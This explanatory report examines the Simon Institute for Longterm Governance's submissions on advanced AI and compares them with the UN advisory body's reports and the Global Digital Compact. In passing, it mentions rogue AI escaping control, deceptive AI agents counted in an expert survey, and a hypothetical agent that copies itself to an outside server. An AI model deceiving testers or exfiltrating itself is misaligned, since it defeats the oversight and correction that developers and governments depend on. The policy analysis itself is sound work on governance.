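# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

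## What is the Simon Institute, and what was the UN's AI advisory body?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works with diplomats and UN staff on international governance of advanced AI. The High-level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary group of 39 experts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. During the same period, UN member states negotiated a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which included some of the same ideas. The institute commented on UN texts throughout 2024, and its comments on the Compact are easily mistaken for comments to the advisory body.

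### From catastrophic risk to AI

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations. The next year they founded EA Geneva, a local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They announced the institute in March 2021 and named it after Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist who formalised the idea that people make decisions with limited mental resources.

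Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, gave the institute's aim as reducing global catastrophic risks, meaning events such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic that could do serious damage across the whole world. AI was not yet the focus. The founders were longtermists, who believe that the interests of future generations should count heavily in decisions made now. They argued, roughly, that no country can remove such risks alone, so governments have to coordinate through international organisations, but officials there have trouble weighing rare, extreme outcomes. In their view, other longtermist groups produced research on these risks, but those that worked on policy dealt mostly with national governments, above all in the United States and Britain. The founders concluded that somebody should help officials around the UN use that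 research, and that Geneva was a sensible place to do it because almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission there.

The founders planned to offer training, do research and build a network of sympathetic officials. They wrote that they "do not plan on making policy recommendations or conducting advocacy campaigns", since public attention could backfire on an organisation that lacked the capacity to handle it. They gave themselves 24 months, after which a governing board would decide whether they had succeeded.

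In its first year the institute mostly acted as a go-between. The Simon Institute's first-year review (2022) gives an example from November 2021, when biosecurity researchers from Oxford came to Geneva for a meeting of the states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute arranged a dinner for them with senior delegates, which cost $6,000 to $7,000. A grantmaker valued the dinner at about $50,000, but this grantmaker worked on longtermist biosecurity and so was hardly impartial. Other plans went less well, because the pandemic pushed most events online and many diplomats would have needed security clearance to join the institute's tabletop exercise on disease outbreaks.

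In April 2022 the institute still preferred general work on risk to work on any single threat, partly because it did not want to look partisan. It narrowed its work to AI in 2023 because it saw AI as one of the most consequential technologies of the time, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy.

Since then, the institute has focused on advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These systems are usually built on a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses, like the model behind ChatGPT. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The fear is that a capable system with other aims could escape human control. Digital Watch lists loss of control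 among the institute's concerns, along with present-day problems such as misinformation and bias.

These models were difficult for the UN to deal with. A UN University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), pointed out that they can improve unexpectedly fast and are hard to govern because they are opaque and current tests are limited. Safety expertise and computing power are concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, so international regulators are short of both. This created an obvious opportunity for a group that could explain the technology to diplomats.

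### What the institute does, and who pays for it

Much of the institute's work is teaching. It has run a three-part briefing series on AI governance for diplomatic missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. It also does research. Before it narrowed its focus, it wrote a study of existential risk and rapid technological change, which Digital Watch calls the first UN report on that subject, and co-wrote a report on escalating hazards with the UN's disaster-risk office. It now comments on draft UN texts, although its founders were at first reluctant to recommend anything. The institute also advises individual officials in private, which leaves almost no public record, so its published comments show only part of what it told people at the UN.

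The Simon Institute had little money at first. By its own count, it took in about 144,000 Swiss francs in its first year. It had asked EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, for roughly $600,000 across six proposals and received $46,000. The funders worried that a young organisation with ambitious public plans had too short a record of careful policy work. The Swiss government agreed to grant it 50,000 francs for a project on existential risk governance.

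Larger sums followed. The EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* reports that by July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records the largest single grant, $1,461,194 over two years, which the foundation filed under potential risks from advanced AI. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data, dates that grant to April 2024, while the advisory body was still at work. Evaluators for Tallinn then recommended $364,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $400,000 in its *SFF-2025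 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

If Tallinn paid those last two sums in full, the grants from these three funders total about $3.4 million. All three gave to the institute because they were concerned about long-term or catastrophic risk. Their funding helps explain why the institute would press the UN on the dangers of the most capable systems, though it doesn't make the institute's advice wrong.

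### The advisory body

In 2020, Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed a UN advisory body on AI. Guterres announced the body's members on 26 October 2023 and gave it twelve months. Its task was "to undertake analysis and advance recommendations for the international governance of AI", according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society. They included the United Arab Emirates' AI minister Omar Al Olama, the Google executive James Manyika and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane.

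Members served in a personal capacity, so ministers and executives on the body did not bind their governments or companies, and the body itself had no binding power. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, reported at the launch that the body would have little power but that its advice might shape a future UN agency for AI. At that point, an interim report with a high-level analysis of options was due by the end of 2023. A final report was due by 31 August 2024 and might detail the "functions, form, and timelines" of such an agency.

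The members first met online on 27 October 2023. They then met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. They also held more than 40 working-group meetings. The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the body's launch. The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, almost three weeks later than originally planned. Its preface describes the text as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in every point. A statement in the report therefore reflects what most of the 39 members could accept, but gives little indication of who proposed or opposed it.

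### How an outside group could reach it

The earliest route was membership. In August 2023 the UN asked for nominations of experts. The UN AI Advisory Body's slide deck *Governing AI for Humanity* reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the United Nations puts the number of nominations above 2,000. About one candidate in fifty got a seat. The office of Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, chose the members with advice from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. Henshall recounts that when reporters asked about conflicts of interest, a senior UN official replied that impartiality would "come about organically" from the mix of interests on the body.

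Groups without a member on the body could still write to it. The United Nations' *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance* asked for papers of about 2,000 words, before 30 September 2023, on key issues for global governance, efforts already under way, or models for new institutions. Contributors emailed their papers to the technology envoy's office, where a planning committee would read them and use them, with attribution, as background for the body's first meeting. The deadline fell almost four weeks before Guterres announced the members, so contributors were writing for the UN staff preparing the agenda and could not know which experts would later see their papers.

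The next opening came with the interim report. Wiaterek (2024), in *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, urged readers of an effective altruism forum to answer the UN's online form, which individuals, groups and organisations could use until 31 March 2024. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson published a completed copy, so its layout is known. Bryson (2024), in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, answered under six headings:

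- opportunities and enablers
- risks and challenges
- guiding principles for new global institutions
- institutional functions, the tasks that the interim report wanted international AI governance to carry out
- other comments on international governance
- any other feedback

Each box took at most 3,000 characters, so a full response could hold 18,000, or something like 3,000 words. Bryson used about 17,400.

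Four of the form's six headings followed the interim report's own chapters, so a group that wanted to raise something the report had left out had to fit it under one of them or put it in the boxes for other comments. Bryson also expected the UN to hand the boxes to different subcommittees, and so repeated the main argument in several of them. Respondents could still attack the report's premises, as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch did on the last day of the consultation. Its *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) objected that the report set up a false balance between risks and opportunities.

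Besides taking written comments, the body consulted people directly. The timeline in the UN AI Advisory Body's slide deck lists more than 50 consultations with over 2,000 people, a survey on risk, and 18 "deep dives", or discussions of single topics with experts. Another slide in the deck gives 16 deep dives and 40-odd consultations, but OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)*, an entry in its database of AI policies, also gives 18 deep dives. Anyone could fill in the form for written comments, while joining a deep dive presumably required an invitation. Deep dive participants could also answer questions, which the form did not allow.

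The deck also reports more than 250 written submissions and over 100 papers. The body drafted its final report in under three months, so it had little time to consider each submission.

Personal contact was another possible means of influence, and the institute knew from an earlier case that it could work. In 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of the UN. The Simon Institute wrote that the philosopher Toby Ord and staff of two research groups had helped get the term "existential risk" into the report through people they knew in the Secretary-General's office. Outsiders usually learn of this kind of influence only when a participant mentions it, because it doesn't appear in any list of formal submissions.

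### Why the Global Digital Compact was a different process

The Compact set out shared principles for digital technology as a whole, with AI as one part. Member states' diplomats negotiated the wording, starting from a first text, called the zero draft, in April 2024. Heads of state adopted the Compact by consensus at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. The negotiators represented governments and needed wording that no government would block, whereas the advisory body's experts answered to nobody for their text and could settle disagreements by majority.

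Comments on the two texts went to different readers. Someone writing to the advisory body could propose an ambitious institution and hope that most of the 39 members would like it, while someone commenting on the Compact had to amend numbered paragraphs in language that rival governments could all sign. The advisory body's form also closed on 31 March, before the Compact's zero draft came out. Schmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, summarised a seven-page response by the Simon Institute in late April. That response concerned the zero draft, so it is not evidence of what the institute told the advisory body.

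In the Compact, governments committed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the advisory body also recommended. They also asked the Secretary-General to take account of the body's proposal for a global AI fund. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) describes the panel and the dialogue as recommendations of the advisory body that then entered the Compact, but the body's final report came out only three days before heads of state adopted the Compact, which is too little time to negotiate such a text. Governments must have known of the ideas earlier, whether from the interim report, from drafts and conversations, or from sources unrelated to the advisory body.

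## What did the Simon Institute ask the UN to do about advanced AI?

The institute first raised advanced AI at the UN in talks about disasters. Digital Watch reports that the institute's staff spoke about the subject during the 2022–2023 review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk, and delivered a study of risks from emerging technologies. This was mostly awareness-raising. The institute made its first detailed requests on AI in 2023, for the Global Digital Compact, while the UN was still collecting ideas for a first draft.

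### The 2023 submission on foundation models

The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* grew out of three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, national delegates, companies, UN staff and civil society. Staff then read what other organisations had sent in by 31 January 2023 and wrote what they called a "maximally complementary submission", meaning one that filled gaps in the others. Because the institute had a reason to skip topics that other groups had covered, an omission is weak evidence about its priorities.

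The Simon Institute also took part in a separate consultation run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute's *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* lists it among 25 participants with varied interests, so the submission can't show what the Simon Institute itself wanted.

In its own submission, the institute began with how developers make foundation models. They don't write a model's behaviour line by line. The models are "progressively 'grown' via human feedback", as the institute put it, and they gain abilities when developers add computing power, although nobody can predict which abilities. Even the engineers don't know how a model reaches its conclusions, so the institute called these systems black boxes. It concluded that developers could not reliably align them with human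 values without more investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. (The account of training is a little compressed. Most of a model's ability comes from earlier training on huge amounts of text, and human feedback mainly shapes how the model uses it.)

The black-box claim dates from 2023. By 2026, researchers can explain some of what happens inside such models, but far from all of it, and methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Understanding a model is also a separate problem from aligning it, because an engineer could understand a model perfectly, find that it pursues the wrong aim, and still need a way to correct that aim.

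From this account the institute drew four principles for the Compact:

- AI's various problems have common causes and solutions, so governments should support better interpretability tools.
- The UN should draw on technical experts, most of whom work in companies and universities, and also give ordinary citizens a say.
- Governments should make developers accountable. A handful of large corporations build the most advanced models, no single country can easily regulate them, and the models' opacity makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm.
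- Governments should weigh AI's risks as part of development policy. Here the institute borrowed from the UN Development Programme and from Oxford research on "differential technological development", which roughly means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### How the four actions would work

The institute thought the UN had too little technical expertise, so it proposed scholarships to send experts from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. It also suggested that the UN Futures Lab, then only a proposal, could hire forecasters to study what AI might soon do, much as the research group Epoch does, and that assemblies of citizens from around the world could supplement a UN board of AI experts. Few governments would object to these ideas, but they would be slow to carry out, and the institute offered no way to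 stop scholarship holders from taking jobs at the companies they had gone to learn from.

The institute wanted independent auditors to examine advanced AI systems, ideally before companies released them. Most AI auditors worked in the United States and Britain, so it also wanted a forum to coordinate them internationally, similar to the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In that forum, experienced nuclear regulators share what they know with regulators in countries that are newer to nuclear power. The forum does not carry out inspections, the work for which the agency is best known. An AI version would presumably spread good auditing methods but have no power to enter a company's premises or block a release.

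The institute called audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to prove that they can be trusted. That is plausible for companies that expect to pass, but those that expect to fail have good reason to avoid an audit or pick a lenient auditor, and the submission does not propose making audits mandatory. Also, if a model's own makers can't explain its conclusions, an outside auditor can do little more than watch how it behaves in tests. Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, later told the advisory body that the science behind such tests was only starting to take shape. It warned that relying too heavily on current methods could lead companies to release unsafe systems.

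The third action was to share reports of AI incidents. Companies and governments would report harms in compatible formats and publish the reports, which would help countries agree on how AI systems fail. The institute asked for special attention to poorer countries, where incidents often go unreported. It also suggested that human rights bodies address whistleblower rights for people who work on advanced AI.

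Deciding what belongs in such a report is difficult. In February 2024 the advisory body co-hosted a workshop with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to the Society's summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024), participants found it unclear what makes an incident "AI-specific". If a self-driving car crashes, for example, both transport and AI authorities may have to respond. It was also unclear whether near misses count and what would happen after someone reported to the UN. One suggestion was that stronger regulators in existing fields, such as health, might do more good than a separate system for AI. The whistleblowing idea got more support, since the summary recommends anonymous channels for reports.

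Finally, the institute wanted international standards bodies such as the ISO and IEC to promote safety standards for AI. Countries could keep different rules as long as the standards were interoperable, which presumably means that one country could use tests and documents produced under another's rules. The institute hoped to avoid a race to the bottom, in which countries loosen their rules to attract developers. The UN technology envoy's office would bring governments together, and companies would contribute ideas. As an example of such an idea, the institute cited Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, and described it as "hard-coded rules". This is inaccurate, because Anthropic writes the principles in ordinary language and trains a model to judge and revise answers by them.

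A standard also has little effect until a government or a customer requires it. The Royal Society summary suggests that enforcement may be the hardest part of harmonising standards, partly because countries guard their sovereignty and some lack the resources.

### Do present harms and loss of control have the same causes?

The Simon Institute's central argument was that AI's problems share the same causes. It listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as risks from existing models, and feared that larger models could undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people's minds. It attributed all of these to a lack of accountability in development and a lack of interpretability tools. If that is right, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about runaway AI can campaign for the same measures.

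The argument was politically convenient. Human rights groups and diplomats from poorer countries might well see loss of control over AI as a distraction from harms people already suffer, and a shared list of remedies gives everyone less to disagree about.

It is also partly correct. Better interpretability tools would help a bank whose model turns down too many loan applicants from one neighbourhood, or a developer who suspects a model of deceiving its testers, because both need to know why the model answers as it does. Audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers are useful in both cases.

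But the institute claimed this of every problem on its list, which is too strong. A government that spies on its citizens with AI may understand its system very well, and the spying gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. Someone who fills a country's social media with invented news wants a model that follows instructions exactly. Better alignment with the user's intentions won't prevent this sort of misuse and could make it easier. Inequality depends a good deal on who owns the computing power, and interpretability doesn't change that.

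The remedies also differ. Incident reports work best for frequent, recoverable harms, because each case helps to prevent the next, but a permanent loss of control might happen only once. Near misses could give some warning if the reporting system includes them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, a comment that researchers at Oxford and New York University sent to the advisory body, suggests that different risks may require different levels of caution, with the most for outcomes that would be extremely severe and difficult to remedy. On that view, audits and compensation might be enough for a biased hiring tool, while a system that could escape human control might have to be stopped before it did any harm.

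A weaker version of the institute's argument is sound. Present harms and loss of control share some causes and remedies, probably enough to build a coalition on, but loss of control also needs separate measures. The 2023 submission included no measures that would have stopped a company from building or releasing a dangerous model.

### What the advisory body heard

The institute published a response to the advisory body's interim report. *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* (2024), a post on an effective altruism forum, links to that response but doesn't describe it, so the post is not evidence of what the institute asked for. According to a comment under the post, the UN had extended its 31 March deadline and was still accepting submissions. No paper from the institute for the 2023 call has been found, nor has a briefing to the body's members.

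Other groups that worry about advanced AI sent the body comments that are public. On 30 March 2024, Apollo Research asked for a new UN AI Observatory to take on several of the institutional functions in the interim report. The observatory would help researchers improve the science of testing AI, for instance by hosting a yearly conference. It would also run a protected channel for national AI safety institutes to exchange information, and keep a database of harms, incidents and near misses. Companies in countries without their own database would report directly to the observatory. If a system caused serious harm in one region, governments elsewhere could then take it off the market quickly. Much of this resembles what the Simon Institute had wanted in 2023 on audits and incidents, except that Apollo Research gave the work to a single organisation.

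The comment from the Global Priorities Institute focused more on the dangers themselves. The philosopher Bradford Saad wrote it with help from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, and 17 people signed it as individuals, including Toby Ord. They objected that the interim report mentioned existential risk from AI only indirectly and with reservations. They wanted the advisory body to discuss it at length, as a threat comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and to adopt the precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage.

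The signatories were also wary of the interim report's support for open-source models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can take the weights back. For emergencies, the signatories proposed crisis exercises and conditional commitments, in which governments would agree in advance how to respond if AI development passed a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The response could be as drastic as a coordinated pause. A good part of the comment discussed the possibility that future AI systems will have moral standing and that people will mistreat them, a subject the Simon Institute's 2023 submission did not mention.

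### The response to the Compact's zero draft

In April 2024 the institute returned to the Compact with a seven-page response to its zero draft. This report takes the contents of that response from Schmidt, who called the account an "imperfect summary", so the emphasis may differ from the institute's. According to Digital Watch, the institute also responded to other versions of the text that year.

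By Schmidt's account, the institute thought the draft ambitious and precise. It liked that the draft went beyond vague principles and proposed four new bodies or mechanisms, while still using existing ones. Teleanu reproduced the draft for Digital Watch in *Global Digital Compact*. Three of the new proposals dealt with AI. A scientific panel would report every six months and give early warnings where necessary, governments and experts would hold a yearly dialogue on AI governance, and a fund would start in 2025 with a target of $100 million.

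Some of the institute's 2023 requests had rough counterparts in the draft, such as cooperation between standards bodies and support for AI talent in developing countries. Hundreds of others had also contributed to the Compact, so the overlap doesn't prove that the institute influenced it. The draft didn't include incident reporting or independent audits for AI models, and Schmidt doesn't list either omission among the institute's complaints.

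The institute complained that the draft treated AI as a single technology. It wanted governments to distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from advanced AI. They could then put strict safety rules on a small number of very capable systems and share the rest more freely with poorer countries. The complaint was fair, since the draft used "AI systems" for everything and left definitions to the future panel. However, the boundary would need regular revision, because a system that is advanced today may be ordinary in two years. The request is compatible with the institute's 2023 argument, which covered only the different harms that foundation models can cause.

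The institute also asked governments to agree on red lines, which the draft lacked. Schmidt defines these as thresholds that would pose unacceptable risks if exceeded. The request went further than anything in the 2023 submission, but in the summary Schmidt gives no example of a red line and doesn't say what should happen when a system crosses one. Apollo Research had expected clearer red lines to emerge over time from incident data, which would be slower but would give governments some evidence to argue from. The conditional commitments in the Global Priorities Institute comment come closer to specifying consequences, because governments would decide in advance how to respond.

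The institute also wanted the Compact to acknowledge the significant contributions of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to the AI supply chain. Schmidt doesn't say which contributions, but the institute presumably meant things like minerals for computer chips and the work of labelling training data. The draft mostly presented developing countries as places that need data, skills and computing power. In a negotiation, a country recognized as a supplier to the industry has a stronger claim to a share of the benefits than one that appears only as a recipient of help.

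Lastly, the institute criticised the draft for not specifying where and how countries would make decisions about AI. Teleanu's copy of the text supports this criticism. The draft described how the General Assembly would set up the panel and the dialogue, and it recognised a "central role" for the UN in supporting AI governance. But the panel would only assess evidence, and the dialogue would build shared understanding and promote standards. If the panel warned of a serious danger, governments would still need to work out where to negotiate a response.

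## How far did the two UN reports match what the institute asked for?

The advisory body came close to the Simon Institute's requests on training and standards, and fairly close on forecasting. It was more cautious about incident reporting, red lines and loss of control, and it proposed nothing on whistleblowers.

### Five principles and seven functions

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Interim Report* (2023) set out five principles and seven institutional functions for the international governance of AI. It did not yet propose any particular institution, because the members wanted to settle first what that governance should achieve.

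The principles are broad. AI governance should include and benefit everyone, which the members took to mean that poorer countries need a real part in decisions and the means to build their own AI. It should serve the public interest through binding rules that governments enforce, since self-regulation by companies is not enough. It should develop alongside rules on data, including shared public datasets for problems such as climate change. It should be universal and work through a network of existing and new institutions, with companies, academics and civil society taking part. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

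The functions are more specific:

1. Assess where AI is heading. Independent experts would report on its likely course and effects, perhaps every six months, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
2. Make national rules compatible. Governments would endorse a global framework at the UN and ground their own rules in international norms.
3. Harmonise standards, safety rules and risk management. This could include a network of the new national AI safety institutes.
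4. Help people develop and use AI across borders, for example through common rules on testing and legal liability.
5. Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models, so that more countries can use AI for development.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold governments and companies to agreed norms, possibly through binding law.

The members ranked these functions by "institutional hardness", with assessment as the softest and compliance as the hardest. They also listed 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Horizon scanning and a scale for classifying AI models by risk might take 6 to 12 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency response capacity with "off-switches", which would matter most if a company lost control of a model, would take the longest, at more than three years.

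### Seven recommendations

Nine months later, in the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body kept the principles and made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also write quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare how they govern AI.
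3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund would help countries that cannot otherwise get these resources. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
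6. A data framework would set common principles for AI training data and promote tools such as model contracts.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General.

The final report has no separate recommendations on emergency response or compliance, two of the functions in the interim report. The members put what remained of incident reporting into the policy dialogue. They discussed compliance at the end of the report, as a job for an agency they had decided not to propose. Three of the seven recommendations (the network, the fund and the data framework) deal mainly with access to AI.

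### Loss of control and systems nobody fully understands

In the interim report, the members sorted risks partly by source. Some come from technical limits, such as bias and false answers, and others from misuse, such as making deepfakes, or from how people interact with machines, as when users trust a system too much. The members then added a group of "larger safety issues", which included autonomous weapons and AI that nobody can control or contain. They acknowledged the concern that such AI could threaten humanity's existence, and noted that people dispute whether and how to assess this. Later they wrote that they could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control".

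In the final report, the body sorted risks by who or what might suffer: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. This works well for a biased hiring tool, because one can name the people it harms and ask who should answer for it. It works less well for loss of control, which could hurt almost anybody and has no entry in the body's list. The report also omits the earlier warning about rogue AI. Loss of control comes up mainly as one item in an expert survey and as a possible reason to create an agency one day. The members said that they had met people who feared even extinction, but that they did not know what the future would bring and had concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities.

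The result was disappointing for the researchers who wrote through the Global Priorities Institute. They had asked for existential risk to have a more prominent role or, failing that, for a passage saying that different risks may call for different levels of caution. The nearest thing in the final report is a remark that in 1975 scientists limited gene-splicing research, tied the level of containment to the estimated risk, and essentially prohibited some experiments they could not be sure of containing. The advisory body's members did not propose the same for AI.

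The reports were much blunter about opacity. The advisory body wrote in its final report that "no one currently understands all of AI's inner workings" well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will develop. The Simon Institute had made a similar point about black boxes to the Compact's drafters in 2023. But the institute wanted governments to support interpretability research, whereas the advisory body used the point mostly to argue for global rules and for holding decision-makers accountable. It named interpretability as one part of AI safety, and its fund could in principle pay for safety tools, but none of its recommendations is specifically about interpretability research.

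### What the expert survey found

The UN technology envoy's office ran the survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts in 68 countries answered. They said whether they expected AI development and adoption to speed up over the next 18 months, and how worried they were that harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread in that time. They then rated each of 14 kinds of harm and could add comments.

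According to the UN AI Advisory Body, 74% of respondents expected technical change to accelerate, and 89% expected adoption to accelerate. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned about harms overall. The most common concern was damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation (78%), followed by the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%), inequality from concentrated ownership of AI (74%), and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups (72%).

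Loss of control ranked near the bottom of the list of harms. Only 42% were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions, a category that covered deceptive AI agents and agents that people can no longer control. The lowest figure was 38%, for unintended interactions among several AI systems. At least half were concerned or very concerned about each of the other harms.

The survey doesn't show that most experts thought loss of control unimportant. The question covered 18 months, so somebody who expected a catastrophe in ten years could answer "not concerned". The respondents also weren't a random sample of AI experts, because the office invited people from its own and the advisory body's networks, and then through referrals.

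More surprisingly, respondents from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, Canada and western Europe, were less concerned about unintended autonomous actions than respondents from everywhere else. On a scale from one to five, they averaged 2.95 and the others averaged 3.28, one of the widest gaps in the survey. Both groups were only "somewhat concerned", but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that mainly rich countries worry about loss of control. The institute could have cited them to diplomats from Africa or Latin America.

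### Request by request

The first six requests in the table come from the institute's 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact. The last two come from Schmidt's summary of the institute's 2024 response to the Compact's zero draft. The advisory body may never have received any of these requests in this form.

| What the institute asked for | Interim report | Final report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
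| Training: scholarships at leading AI centres for experts from poorer countries | Function 5, on sharing talent | Recommendation 4, which includes fellowships at universities and technology companies | Close |
| Auditing: independent checks, ideally before release, and a forum for auditors | No audit scheme; function 3 would link safety institutes | No recommendation; the standards exchange would cover ways to evaluate AI | Weak |
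| Incident sharing: compatible, public reports from companies and governments | Function 6, with global monitoring and emergency response | Recommendation 2, voluntary sharing of incidents that strain state agencies | Partial, weaker in the final report |
| Standards: interoperable safety standards from existing bodies | Function 3 | Recommendation 3 | Close |
| Forecasting: UN experts who study what AI may soon do | Function 1, with horizon scanning | Recommendation 1, with a yearly report and extra reports on new risks | Fairly close |
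| Whistleblowing: attention to the rights of people who work on advanced AI | None | None | None |
| Red lines: thresholds of unacceptable risk | One against autonomous targeting of people; others left as a question | Red lines for military use; for AI research, only a future possibility | Partial |
| Separate treatment of narrow and advanced AI | None | None among the recommendations | None |

The fellowships are almost exactly what the institute had in mind, and they have the same weakness, since people who train abroad may stay there. In a second survey for the advisory body, about 70 experts familiar with poorer countries rated the importance of obstacles to using AI for growth and development. The difficulty of keeping trained people at home averaged 4.37 out of 5.

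The body's modest approach to standards seems reasonable. It counted 117 AI standards from the main international organisations by June 2024, but those organisations had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness". Another set of UN standards would probably have added to the confusion. An exchange could make the existing standards easier to compare, though it would have no power to enforce them.

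The proposals on incidents weakened most clearly between the two reports. In the interim report, the members wanted a global capacity to monitor, report and respond quickly, and pointed to how countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. The final report proposed that participants in the dialogue "share voluntarily" significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". That threshold is high. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server and its developer shut it down within the hour, no state agency would have had to act, so the incident would not qualify, though other developers would badly want to know about it. A voluntary scheme also gives governments little reason to report embarrassing failures.

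The reports also fell short of what the institute asked for on auditing. The members described independent auditing of training data as one benefit of more open AI systems, and wanted the fund to support testing tools. Neither would give outsiders the right to examine a closed model before its release.

Red lines are harder to judge. The members thought it essential to define unlawful military uses, including letting AI choose and attack targets by itself. For other kinds of AI, they mostly asked questions. The interim report raised the problem of what should trigger a red line and who would police it, with the ban on human cloning as a possible model. In a footnote to the final report, the members answered that red lines would work only with worldwide support and some way to monitor compliance. Another footnote suggests that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable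 systems. The most practical step is in a list of possible first-year tasks for the AI office, which includes "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" as an early topic for the dialogue. This is fairly close to what the institute wanted, but it is a suggested agenda item and does not bind any government.

The advisory body often used the phrase "advanced AI" without defining it or giving such systems their own rules. One could defend this, because a UN panel has to interest countries whose main problem is getting access to AI at all. A month before the final report, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, argued that the UN should run a broad assessment while a separate body led by independent scientists reported each year on the risks of advanced AI. A single organisation doing both might lose speed and focus. The advisory body moved closer to this view when it asked its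 proposed panel to build on an existing scientific report on advanced AI that Britain had commissioned.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend a new AI agency, and its members considered one. In paragraph 181 of its final report, it gave two reasons for not recommending one. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". Feedback on the interim report had also suggested that governments would need to agree on treaty obligations first, because without them an agency would have nothing to enforce. Some groups, however, had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth".

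The members also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to make a weapon. AI has countless uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The members expected that AI weapons would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. This is a fair objection to policing all AI, but it is weaker against an agency that deals only with the most advanced systems, because, as the members noted elsewhere, those systems keep getting more expensive and are arguably the most important to control. The institute's distinction between narrow and advanced AI would have helped separate these two cases.

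Three developments could reopen the question, in the members' view:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check that countries meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. These functions cover much of what was missing from the seven recommendations.

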